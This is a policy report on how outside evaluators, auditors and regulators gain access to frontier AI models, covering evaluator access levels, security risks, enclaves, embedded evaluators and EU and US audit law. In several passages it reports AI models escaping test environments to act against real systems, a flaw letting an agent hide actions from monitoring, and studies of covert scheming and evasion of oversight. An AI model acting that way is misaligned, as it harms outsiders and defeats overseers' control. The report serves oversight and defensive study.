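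OpenAI acknowledges on its application page that its checks will not prevent all misuse. In its troubleshooting guide, the company says it corrected a technical issue in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked their holders to reapply. It does not say how many accounts were involved or whether the issue had let in people who should have failed the checks. Outsiders would find it difficult to detect misuse by a member, because the companies and their customers hold the prompts.

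### Private companies as gatekeepers

Axios's *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes AI companies as a new centre of power that helps decide which defenders get the best tools. Competitive advantage in cybersecurity used to come largely from talent, data and infrastructure, but it now also comes from access to models. The security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos Preview from the first day. Outside the programme, a rival had to compete without the model, and a hospital or water company had to defend itself without it.

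The objection was strongest in the first months of Glasswing, when Anthropic explained its general reasoning but published no criteria that outsiders could use to judge whether they qualified. The October rules partly answer it, because a testing firm can now see what evidence Anthropic wants, although providing that evidence does not guarantee approval. OpenAI's criteria are vaguer and include the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which probably favours organisations that are already well known. Freelance researchers cannot apply for the upper tiers at either company, however good their record. A foreign grid operator that wants Specialized Access needs a review involving the US government, so the company does not decide alone in that tier, but the process is no more open.

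Rejected applicants have little recourse. Anthropic lets them reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence, but the same company reviews the new application. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it.

The main defence of these programmes is that a company can act quickly. Anthropic went from about 50 partners to about 200 in two months, and it now aims to answer Defense applications in two days. A public licensing body would have needed time to write its rules while the flaws stayed unfixed. A company can also withdraw access as soon as it sees abuse, whereas a regulator might first have to give notice and hold a hearing. Publishing the checks in full would help impostors prepare for them. And giving Mythos Preview to a selected group was surely better than keeping it from everyone or releasing it to attackers as well,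 if those were the alternatives.

This is a good defence of what Anthropic did in April, but a weaker one for a permanent system. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need advanced cyber tools, and it suggested at the launch of Glasswing that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run such projects. The company could still suspend a suspicious account at once and let someone independent make the final decision afterwards, with little loss of security. The people who lost Daybreak Blue through OpenAI's own error would have benefited from such a review, since OpenAI apologised to them but did not promise to restore their access.

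## How outside evaluators get access, and on what terms

A small group of private evaluators tests frontier models alongside the government institutes. Most are nonprofits, and they generally get access because a developer agrees to give it. The best known are METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which measures how much AI agents can do by themselves, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. Their access has ranged from a few days with an API key to a desk in the developer's office.

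METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 illustrates the usual terms. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw chain of thought, a setup guide for OpenAI's coding software, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk (METR, 2026). OpenAI could end the API access by cancelling a key. METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post about the work.

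METR says on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no compensation for its assessments, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments help validate its safety claims and protect it against blind spots.

### Three levels of access

Outside evaluators often have very little time. Apollo and the UK's AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but can't design new tests or repeat the ones that failed. A developer can then truthfully announce that outsiders tested its model, but readers can't tell from this how thorough the testing could be.

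Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to make such announcements comparable. Each level specifies a kind of model access, an amount of information and a minimum number of working days. The higher levels include everything in the lower ones.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, read its chain of thought, switch filters on and off, and try helpful-only versions and checkpoints (versions saved during training) | System prompt, intended behaviour, dangerous topics in the training data, assertions about internal test results, and how the safeguards work and perform | At least 20 |
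| AL2 | Fine-tune it on any data, change how it picks words, and see word probabilities and the filters' responses | Settings used when the model runs, connections to tools, and detailed methods behind internal tests | At least 20 |
| AL3 | Read and change its internal states, fine-tune it towards a goal the evaluator defines, and test the filters separately | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, and rules on staff access | More than 20 |

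The extra access at AL2 can make a result much more precise. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer about once in 500 attempts. An evaluator who can only query it might try 300 times, never see the answer and conclude that the model doesn't know it. With word probabilities, the evaluator can read off the chance of that answer.

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for a significant jump in ability, and AL3 for a step change or when the decision to release depends on the evaluation. They think developers could provide AL2 today through APIs and non-disclosure agreements without much security risk. On that scale, METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly AL1. METR lists access to the chain of thought and the railfree version, but not to fine-tuning, word probabilities or earlier checkpoints.

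### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The levels are meant to give content to the word "appropriate" in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Developers that sign the Code commit to giving independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues rely mainly on four of its provisions:

- Measure 3.5 covers monitoring after release. Signatories give external evaluators the versions of a model with the fewest safety mitigations, along with its chains of thought.
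- Appendix 3.2 concerns elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it is really able to do. Evaluators may need extra tools for this, such as fine-tuning or a view of the model's internal states.
- Appendix 3.3 requires an assessment of how well the safeguards work, including when somebody is trying to defeat them.
- Appendix 3.4 covers resources. Evaluation teams should get the system prompt, training data, test sets and past results where these are appropriate to the risk and the method, and at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

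The Code also ranks techniques as "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative", and Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3. They concede that others may read the Code differently. Their extension of Measure 3.5 from models already on the market to testing before release is especially open to dispute. They justify it on the grounds that the security risks and costs are likely to be similar, but a developer could reply that a leak before launch does more commercial damage, and that the drafters would have written the same rule for both periods if they had wanted it.

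Calling AL1 "best practice" also overstates how widely it is followed. It requires 20 working days, while the evaluators of Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had found no developer that had given evaluators more than 20. This makes AL1 a useful target, but a signatory could argue that it is not yet accepted practice because hardly any company follows it.

### Which access creates which risk

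Developers usually cite security to justify restricting access. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) set out the dangers that different kinds of access create. Their study comes from a taskforce at the defence think tank RUSI, which consulted 39 experts, mostly through three online workshops between October and December 2025. Google supported the project, and people from frontier developers took part. The study covers only closed models and non-government evaluators.

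The authors sort the risks into seven categories:

- model theft, in which someone gets a working copy by taking the weights or by distillation;
- capability reconstruction, in which someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model;
- model manipulation, such as planting a hidden backdoor;
- jailbreaks and other ways around the safeguards;
- accidental exposure of sensitive material;
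- credential compromise, in which an attacker steals an evaluator's login or key;
- access persistence, in which access continues after the authorised period and somebody exploits it.

They treat weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible outcome of the others. Their example of accidental exposure is LLaMA, which Meta sent to approved outside researchers in 2023 without adequate restrictions. The full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

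The Access–Risk Matrix sets these categories against eight kinds of access, including ordinary queries and access to the computers that run the model. A "high" rating means that an attack would be significantly harder without that access, "medium" that the access meaningfully helps, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. By these ratings, the ability to change a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access, and queries and evaluation data are the least dangerous. The ratings are expert judgements that the paper describes as indicative.

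The cell where queries meet access persistence is rated medium. For example, an evaluator might have an API key for a 20-day test. If nobody cancels the key when the contract ends, a former employee could still have it on a laptop. That person couldn't copy the weights, but could query the model for months and collect enough answers to train another model or find a reliable jailbreak. The rating is probably medium rather than high because other people could attempt much the same through a public account, although the key makes it easier.

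The study describes three kinds of mitigation for this risk. The developer programs the key to expire automatically. Both sides check who still has access and go through a termination checklist when the work ends. The contract sets an end date and provides for finding dormant accounts. Automatic expiry matters most here because it works even if everyone forgets to revoke the key. For comparison, the study rates persistence as high where evaluators have access to the computing infrastructure, since that access is the hardest to detect and revoke.

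In August 2026 the evaluator METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys earlier that year and later probed its public infrastructure. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. A key to a railfree model would have been much more valuable to them.

The matrix has some odd gaps. It marks access persistence as "not applicable" to permission to read a model's internals, including its weights. Yet an evaluator who lawfully receives the weights and keeps them after the deadline has the most persistent access of all. Hurel and colleagues cover copied weights under model theft, where they recommend a contractual duty to destroy data, but forgetting to delete a backup is quite different from theft. Their list of mitigations also has no separate entry for model manipulation, although they consider write access the riskiest kind.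 The closest control, fine-tuning in a sealed environment, appears under jailbreaks.

The study also deliberately leaves out models that misbehave by themselves, covering only risks that people cause or amplify. This limit was reasonable for workshops held in 2025, but within months of the study's publication in May 2026, the kind of misbehavior it left out had interrupted outside testing.

### Running a model without being able to copy it

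To guard against theft of the weights, Hurel and colleagues recommend secure enclaves, also called trusted execution environments. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner cannot look into. With one, a developer can let an evaluator work closely with a model, possibly on the evaluator's own premises, without handing over a usable copy. In outline it works like this:

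1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that will load the model, run the tests and return certain results. Both can inspect it beforehand.
2. A processor with the right hardware sets aside an isolated area of memory and encrypts it. Other software on the machine, including the operating system, sees only scrambled data.
3. The processor computes a digital fingerprint of the program in the enclave and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This step is called attestation. The developer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the agreed program. If someone has added a line that saves the weights to a disk, the fingerprints won't match.
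4. The developer has already supplied the weights in encrypted form. Once the attestation passes, it sends the decryption key through a protected channel that only the enclave can read. The evaluator can send in confidential test questions the same way, so that the developer does not see them either.
5. The model runs inside the enclave. A filter lets out only the agreed results, for example test scores and short answers, and blocks anything that resembles the weights.
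6. When the test ends, the enclave shuts down and its memory is lost. The developer refuses to release the key again, and the encrypted file left on the disk is useless.

This would largely prevent a tester from running the model after the agreed period ends. The developer wouldn't need a certificate of deletion, because the evaluator never had a readable file to delete. If attestation also covers the weights file and the developer shares the released model's fingerprint, the evaluator can later check whether the released model is the one it tested.

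The protection depends on the chip's design, the chip's maker and the filter. A narrow filter may block the internal measurements that made deep access worthwhile, while a loose one may let a patient evaluator piece together parts of the model. Hurel and colleagues list side-channel attacks among the risks to the computers that run a model. In such an attack, someone works out secrets from indirect signs such as timing or power use. A frontier model also runs on many chips at once, so the enclave has to cover the connections between them. Even with an enclave, staff who find a jailbreak will still know it after the test ends.

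Charnock and colleagues think privacy tools of this kind must become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale. They cite 2024 work that still required all parties to be online at the same time. They wrote that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not piloted white-box access on any closed model. There were therefore no results or costs from an enclave test of that depth to compare with those of ordinary API testing.

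### Pilots inside the developer's building

Developers have instead tried the low-tech approach of bringing the evaluator to the model. In early 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

OpenAI ran a similar pilot from 21 July to 11 August. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, sent one researcher each. The two could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that "never left the premises". These restrictions had much the same effect as the enclave, since the researchers could examine a great deal but take away little except what they remembered.

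The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that an agent could have used to keep hundreds of its actions out of the monitoring system. That is a good result for two people working for three weeks, though OpenAI staff also spent time escorting and briefing them. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes, which would have required another visit.

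OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators, METR and Redwood, could not independently disclose what it had redacted. Readers of the summary therefore couldn't tell whether anything important was missing. The evaluators had agreed to these terms in advance and said they expected more openness in future evaluations.

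METR had shown that spring that better terms were possible. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. METR stated at the start that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. This statement helps readers judge how far to trust the report without revealing confidential information.

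### The halt to outside cyber tests

Even an evaluator with good terms can lose access within a day. In several cyber evaluations during 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards reached the internet, in some cases through a misconfigured test environment, and acted against real systems. On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts and stopped all cyber evaluations.

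Dey, in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*, reported on 31 August that Anthropic had restarted outside testing. The pause thus lasted up to 39 days, while the company's internal testing stopped only briefly. Outside organisations that test models with reduced cyber safeguards must now keep the model in an isolated system with no internet access by default, check that the system is secure before they begin, and monitor the model throughout the test. Anthropic also uses a classifier that can halt the test if it detects an escape attempt.

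Anthropic was surely right to stop, because it had found that its models could reach outsiders who had not consented, and it didn't yet know how often this had happened. The pause also shows that the company controls evaluators' access, since it could suspend evaluators that had done nothing wrong and set the conditions for their return. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls the incidents a failure of operational security and also attributes them to alignment problems in the models, including a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company planned to have METR carry out an independent review.

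On 4 August, OpenAI promised to review its terms for outside tests, but it did not announce a general halt to them. The review would cover how to identify higher-risk evaluations and agree on their scope, when to allow internet access or lowered safeguards, how to isolate models and handle credentials, and when to stop a test (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI also wanted clearer rules on who must report an incident. Evaluators can stop testing too. Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, had already paused its own evaluations.

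The new isolation rules may make a model appear less dangerous than it is, because they remove the internet connection that a real attacker would use to download tools and look things up. The rules apply "by default", which suggests that Anthropic can allow exceptions. An evaluator who wants a realistic test now has to ask for an exception, and Anthropic, whose model is being tested, decides whether to grant it.

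### The September pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company and give them access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would match the commitment. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence".

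Negotiations soon became difficult. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded staff would carry secrets to a rival. Possible precautions included having employees observe the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over full reports and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Evaluators could not disclose this in the summer pilot with METR and Redwood.

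By 15 October, Anthropic and METR had agreed on access terms. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing what it had to remove. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

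Employee-level access lets METR see how Anthropic handles its risks from day to day, which access to a model alone, even at AL3, would not show. But it is narrower than AL3 in other ways, and an evaluator who isn't given the model's architecture would struggle to do the white-box work that AL3 describes.

Anthropic has three tiers of terms for outside evaluators, and METR has the best. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio started in this tier by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider promoting SecureBio after that review. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge.

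On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The commentator thezvi quotes the main terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. METR is examining misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce has six weeks to check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers improve safety.

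All four organisations are credible choices, and some of their access goes well beyond what Charnock and colleagues had found in January. Four months is far more than 20 working days, and Apollo gets unreleased models, training checkpoints and relevant training data. Still, thezvi argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, and he seems to be right. The agreements are short pilots on fixed subjects, and the evaluators can't see OpenAI's internal Slack messages and may talk only to people OpenAI allows. None of the four is checking whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. It presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the voluntary White House accord, which is a lower standard than employee-level access.

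### Whether standing access protects independence

An evaluator who works inside a company for months learns things that no API test could reveal. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release does not manage risk adequately, because a model can be dangerous while only the company's own staff are using it. An evaluator inside the company can follow that internal use, read incident reports and notice when a safety case leaves something out. The company also finds it harder to maintain a good impression for six months than for a week. In that sense, standing access makes evaluators more independent, because they rely less on what the company chooses to show them.

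It also makes the evaluator easier to influence. The company chooses its evaluators, and one that wants to return has a reason to be agreeable. Financial ties add to the pressure. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture does not meet that condition, though Faculty's staff may still do honest work.

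METR is in a stronger position. It takes no fee, and by August it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it could lose a developer's goodwill without losing its funding. But it could not replace the access that developer provides. If Anthropic withdrew the six laptops, METR would have very little left to evaluate at that company.

Embedded evaluators also need employees who will talk to them, and METR had asked for private staff interviews. Events at OpenAI may discourage such conversations. In October the company dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't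 tell who is right. Either way, a cautious employee might decide that speaking frankly with Apollo isn't worth the risk. Under its agreement, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

The small number of evaluators is another limit. Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams, rotating staff and processes examined over decades, and that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". They would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. The comparison also fails on authority, because a bank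 cannot dismiss its examiners over a report it disliked, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

An evaluator's independence depends more on its publication terms than on where it works. An evaluator who may publish without approval and publicly dispute a redaction can at least warn readers that something is missing. METR has that right at Anthropic. Apollo's terms at OpenAI are fairly close, since OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. SecureBio does not currently have that right, and METR did not have it when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol.

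Short engagements can undo some of this even if the developer censors nothing. If Apollo's four months of access end just as it publishes a damaging report, OpenAI can respond by declining to renew. A contract could reduce the pressure this puts on evaluators by running for some months past publication, or by requiring the company to give notice and public reasons before it ends access early. Neither term would stop a developer from acting immediately in an emergency, as Anthropic did in July.

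## Access and audit rights written into law

METR works inside Anthropic by invitation, which Anthropic can withdraw. Legislators have begun to write some outside access into law. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose AI model and fine a developer that refuses. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, and California is setting rules for who may work as one. The laws differ greatly in what they let an outsider see, and only the European one clearly provides access to the model itself.

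### When the European Commission may evaluate a model

*Article 92*, in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, lets the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act. The Office may do this only if the information it has already requested under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause across the EU. In both cases, it must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

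Under the EU AI Act, the AI Office may investigate risks "in particular following" an alert from the Act's scientific panel, so it can also start without one, although Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the alert as the trigger. To check compliance, however, the office must first ask for information, and a developer that answers fully may never have to provide access to its model.

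The office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. If the Commission then requests access, it must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons for the request, the deadline, and the fines for failing to comply.

Article 92 mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It does not mention weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the detailed procedure, does. The Commission may ask for:

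- use of the model through an API;
- internal access, including everything the developer's own employees can reach;
- the source code and the weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it.

The developer must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can set minimum speeds and capacity, so a developer could not comply by offering an API that answers ten questions an hour. The Commission must specify the technical means and conditions of access in its decision, and the access must suit the purpose. For example, an evaluator might need the weights to test whether fine-tuning would remove a model's refusals to answer questions about nerve agents, but would hardly need them to test whether the model refuses in the first place.

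The regulation leaves open whether "access to model weights" means examining them on the developer's servers or receiving a copy. If the Commission examines them on the developer's servers, its access is revocable, at least technically. If it receives a copy, it is like a tester who still has the weights after the testing period ends.

The Commission may also require a developer to disable logs that would record what the evaluators do, whereas in most of the arrangements described so far the developer could monitor the tester. A developer that could read the test questions in its logs might train its model to pass the tests. But logs also help a developer notice that a thief is using an evaluator's key, and without logs the developer would have to rely on the Commission's security.

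### Experts, secrecy and fines

The Commission can appoint independent experts from a standing list, from the scientific panel or through a procurement procedure to carry out an evaluation for it. When it assesses their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research have recent agreements with developers, so the Commission would have to weigh those before appointing either. The rule does not automatically exclude them. This flexibility is useful because a strict ban would rule out many of the people who know how to do this work.

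The developer can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission can end the appointment in response only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

Experts must protect business secrets and maintain adequate security throughout their appointment. The regulation also applies Article 78(2) of the Act to them. Under that provision, authorities may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. Neither CAISI nor AISI has published as much about deletion. However, the regulation does not require proof of deletion or name anyone outside the Commission to check it.

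This regulation is stricter about the outside lawyers and technical experts who read the Commission's file than about the experts who examine a model's weights. A developer facing a fine may send named outside lawyers and technical experts to read the unredacted file, which could contain other companies' secrets. The Commission decides how long they may read it and can require them to do so on its premises. If one of them joins the developer or another company in the same market within three years of the investigation's end, that person must assure the Commission that they no longer have the documents. An expert who has examined a model's weights has a lasting duty of professional secrecy, but this regulation doesn't require a similar assurance if the expert later joins a rival.

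A developer that refuses access risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of no more than 50 pages. It normally has five years from the conduct to impose the fine, but each request for access restarts that period, usually up to a total of ten years.

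In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures without waiting for any of this. It can do so if a developer appears to have infringed the Act and there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health. The measures can include keeping the model off the EU market. This could have a similar effect to the US export order of June 2026, but the grounds are public in advance and a developer can at least argue that they don't apply.

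### What the Commission has done since August

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and the detailed regulation took effect eight days later. Most of the documented steps are preparatory. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June, presumably to the scientific panel.

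It is unclear whether the Commission has demanded access to any model yet. Neither Article 92 nor the regulation requires it to announce a request, so an evaluation could be under way without the public knowing. The office might also learn what it needs from a structured dialogue and never issue a request.

### Illinois: an audit every year

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first US law to require third-party audits of large AI developers. The audit requirement applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. They must hire an independent auditor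 annually from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify.

The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the section of the Act on "frontier AI frameworks". In its framework, a company explains how it deals with catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. But the Act mostly lets the company decide what to promise on each subject, so a company that promises little could pass its audit more easily than one with an ambitious framework.

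Auditors get "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The Act doesn't specify whether "materials" include the model. An auditor could argue that it has to run the model to check a claim about the model's abilities, and a developer could reply that the internal test report is enough.

The developer may also require auditors to work on its premises, and may limit their note-taking, copying and retention of materials. These limits are a sensible defence against leaks, but the Act also requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which normally expect auditors to document their evidence. If a developer banned all notes, its auditor would find it difficult to meet those standards or to defend the report if someone later disputed it. The legislature evidently expected auditors to keep some papers, since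 it exempted any of their notes and working papers that reach state officials from freedom-of-information requests.

The auditor's report, signed by the lead auditor, must cover any material deviations from the requirements, the company's internal controls, the audit's methods, the kind of information reviewed and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and must explain them as far as it can without revealing what it removed. The Act gives the auditor no right to publish separately or to dispute a redaction, a right that METR has at Anthropic.

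State officials also receive a redacted report, and the Act does not make clear whether they can ever get the full one. It gives them access "with redactions", but elsewhere it exempts any unredacted copy in their possession from public disclosure.

To protect the auditor's independence, the Act bars any financial interest between auditor and developer and any payment that depends on the audit's result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The Act sets no cooling-off period for staff who move between the two, and no limit on how many years a developer may use the same auditor.

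Under the Act, giving a model to a third party mainly for research or evaluation does not count as "deploying" it, so a developer can let an outside tester use an unreleased model without first publishing the transparency report that a launch requires.

### California: rules for the auditors

California enacted two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026, but neither requires a developer to hire one. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria and procedures by January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the agency designates as having expertise in assessing AI risks (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The law does not require the state to certify any of these auditors by that date, although The Next Web describes it as doing so. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

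An organisation that wants the designation must disclose its methods and show that it has qualified staff. The agency must consider whether the organisation manages conflicts of interest and remains free from the control of the companies it assesses. The organisation may charge market rates, but not a fee that depends on the result. Each year it must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any changes in its funding, but it does not have to report its findings about any company. The law gives it no right to see a model, so what it may examine, keep and publish would depend on its contract with the developer.

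Developers have less reason to volunteer than under earlier drafts. One version would have given the developer of a certified model a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, and a later one would have created a presumption that such a developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, a court can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

The companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors who check a company's internal controls for compliance with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public register by January 2029, and from then on nobody may sell or carry out such an audit without registering. A registered auditor may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if it has an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It also may not punish employees for whistleblowing.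 The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate and remove an auditor from the register. Licensed accountants can qualify for an exemption from some of these rules because their board already supervises them.

California is setting up a register of auditors who could do the audits Illinois requires, but those audits begin a year before the register has to open. If "state law" means only California law, a firm that audits a San Francisco developer to meet the Illinois requirement may not have to register.

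### The White House accord

The voluntary accord that OpenAI and other AI companies signed with the White House on 29 September 2026 also relies on outside auditors. On 3 December, the administration announced deadlines that include 31 December 2026 for an external auditor.

That is a full year before the first Illinois audit is due, which is the accord's main advantage. But because the accord is voluntary, a company that misses the deadline would not face a statutory fine. Each company's contract with its auditor presumably sets what the auditor may see, keep and publish. An Illinois auditor would have to check whether a company keeps its own safety promises, which the evaluator agreements that OpenAI counts towards the accord do not cover.

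Illinois lets a developer satisfy its Act by complying with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that state officials have designated as equivalent. To be designated, the federal measure must require independent audits on similar or stricter terms. The accord is unlikely to qualify in its present form, though the administration could turn parts of it into a measure that does.

### The right to come back

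Suppose a developer launches a model in March 2028, updates it in June and replaces it in November. An evaluator who tested it in February can report on the February version. An Illinois auditor who arrives the following year can ask whether the June update went through the checks the company promised, and whether anyone acted on the previous year's recommendations. Between audits, the auditor has no access to the company's materials and cannot run the model.

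Illinois law gives no particular auditor a right to return. The developer must hire an auditor every year, but it can replace a critical firm with a more agreeable one. If it also prevented the old auditor from keeping notes, the new one would have to start from the previous report, which the developer must keep in full for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward.

The Commission can evaluate a model again whenever it has grounds to, rather than on a fixed schedule. It can also reopen a closed case, for instance because the model's risks have changed significantly.

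Article 92 gives the Commission a right to use the model to evaluate it, but not to translate documents with it, rent it out or build a product on it, so even this access falls short of ownership. The developer also keeps practical control unless it hands over a copy, because the Commission depends on it to run the model. If the developer refused access, the Commission could fine it or act against its sales in Europe, but neither text lets officials seize the weights.

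### How much assurance each right could give

An audit required by law may still not be very informative. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an auditor's conclusion. The costs in the table are their rough estimates.

| Level | Length | Typical access | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | API use of several versions of a model, and some internal information | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
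| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box access, safety documents, incident records and staff interviews | Long-running concealment and undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of this, plus surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

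In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the best that had been achieved in practice. They recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They did not think either of the top two levels was feasible yet.

AAL-2 is the highest level the Commission can realistically reach for now, and it would still need enough skilled people to get there. Its legal powers could support more than AAL-2 for a single model, since it can demand weights and employee-level access, and the regulation provides for information in real time. But an AAL-3 auditor can examine any system or decision in the company, while Article 92 concerns the particular model under evaluation, so a secret training run for a different model could go undetected.

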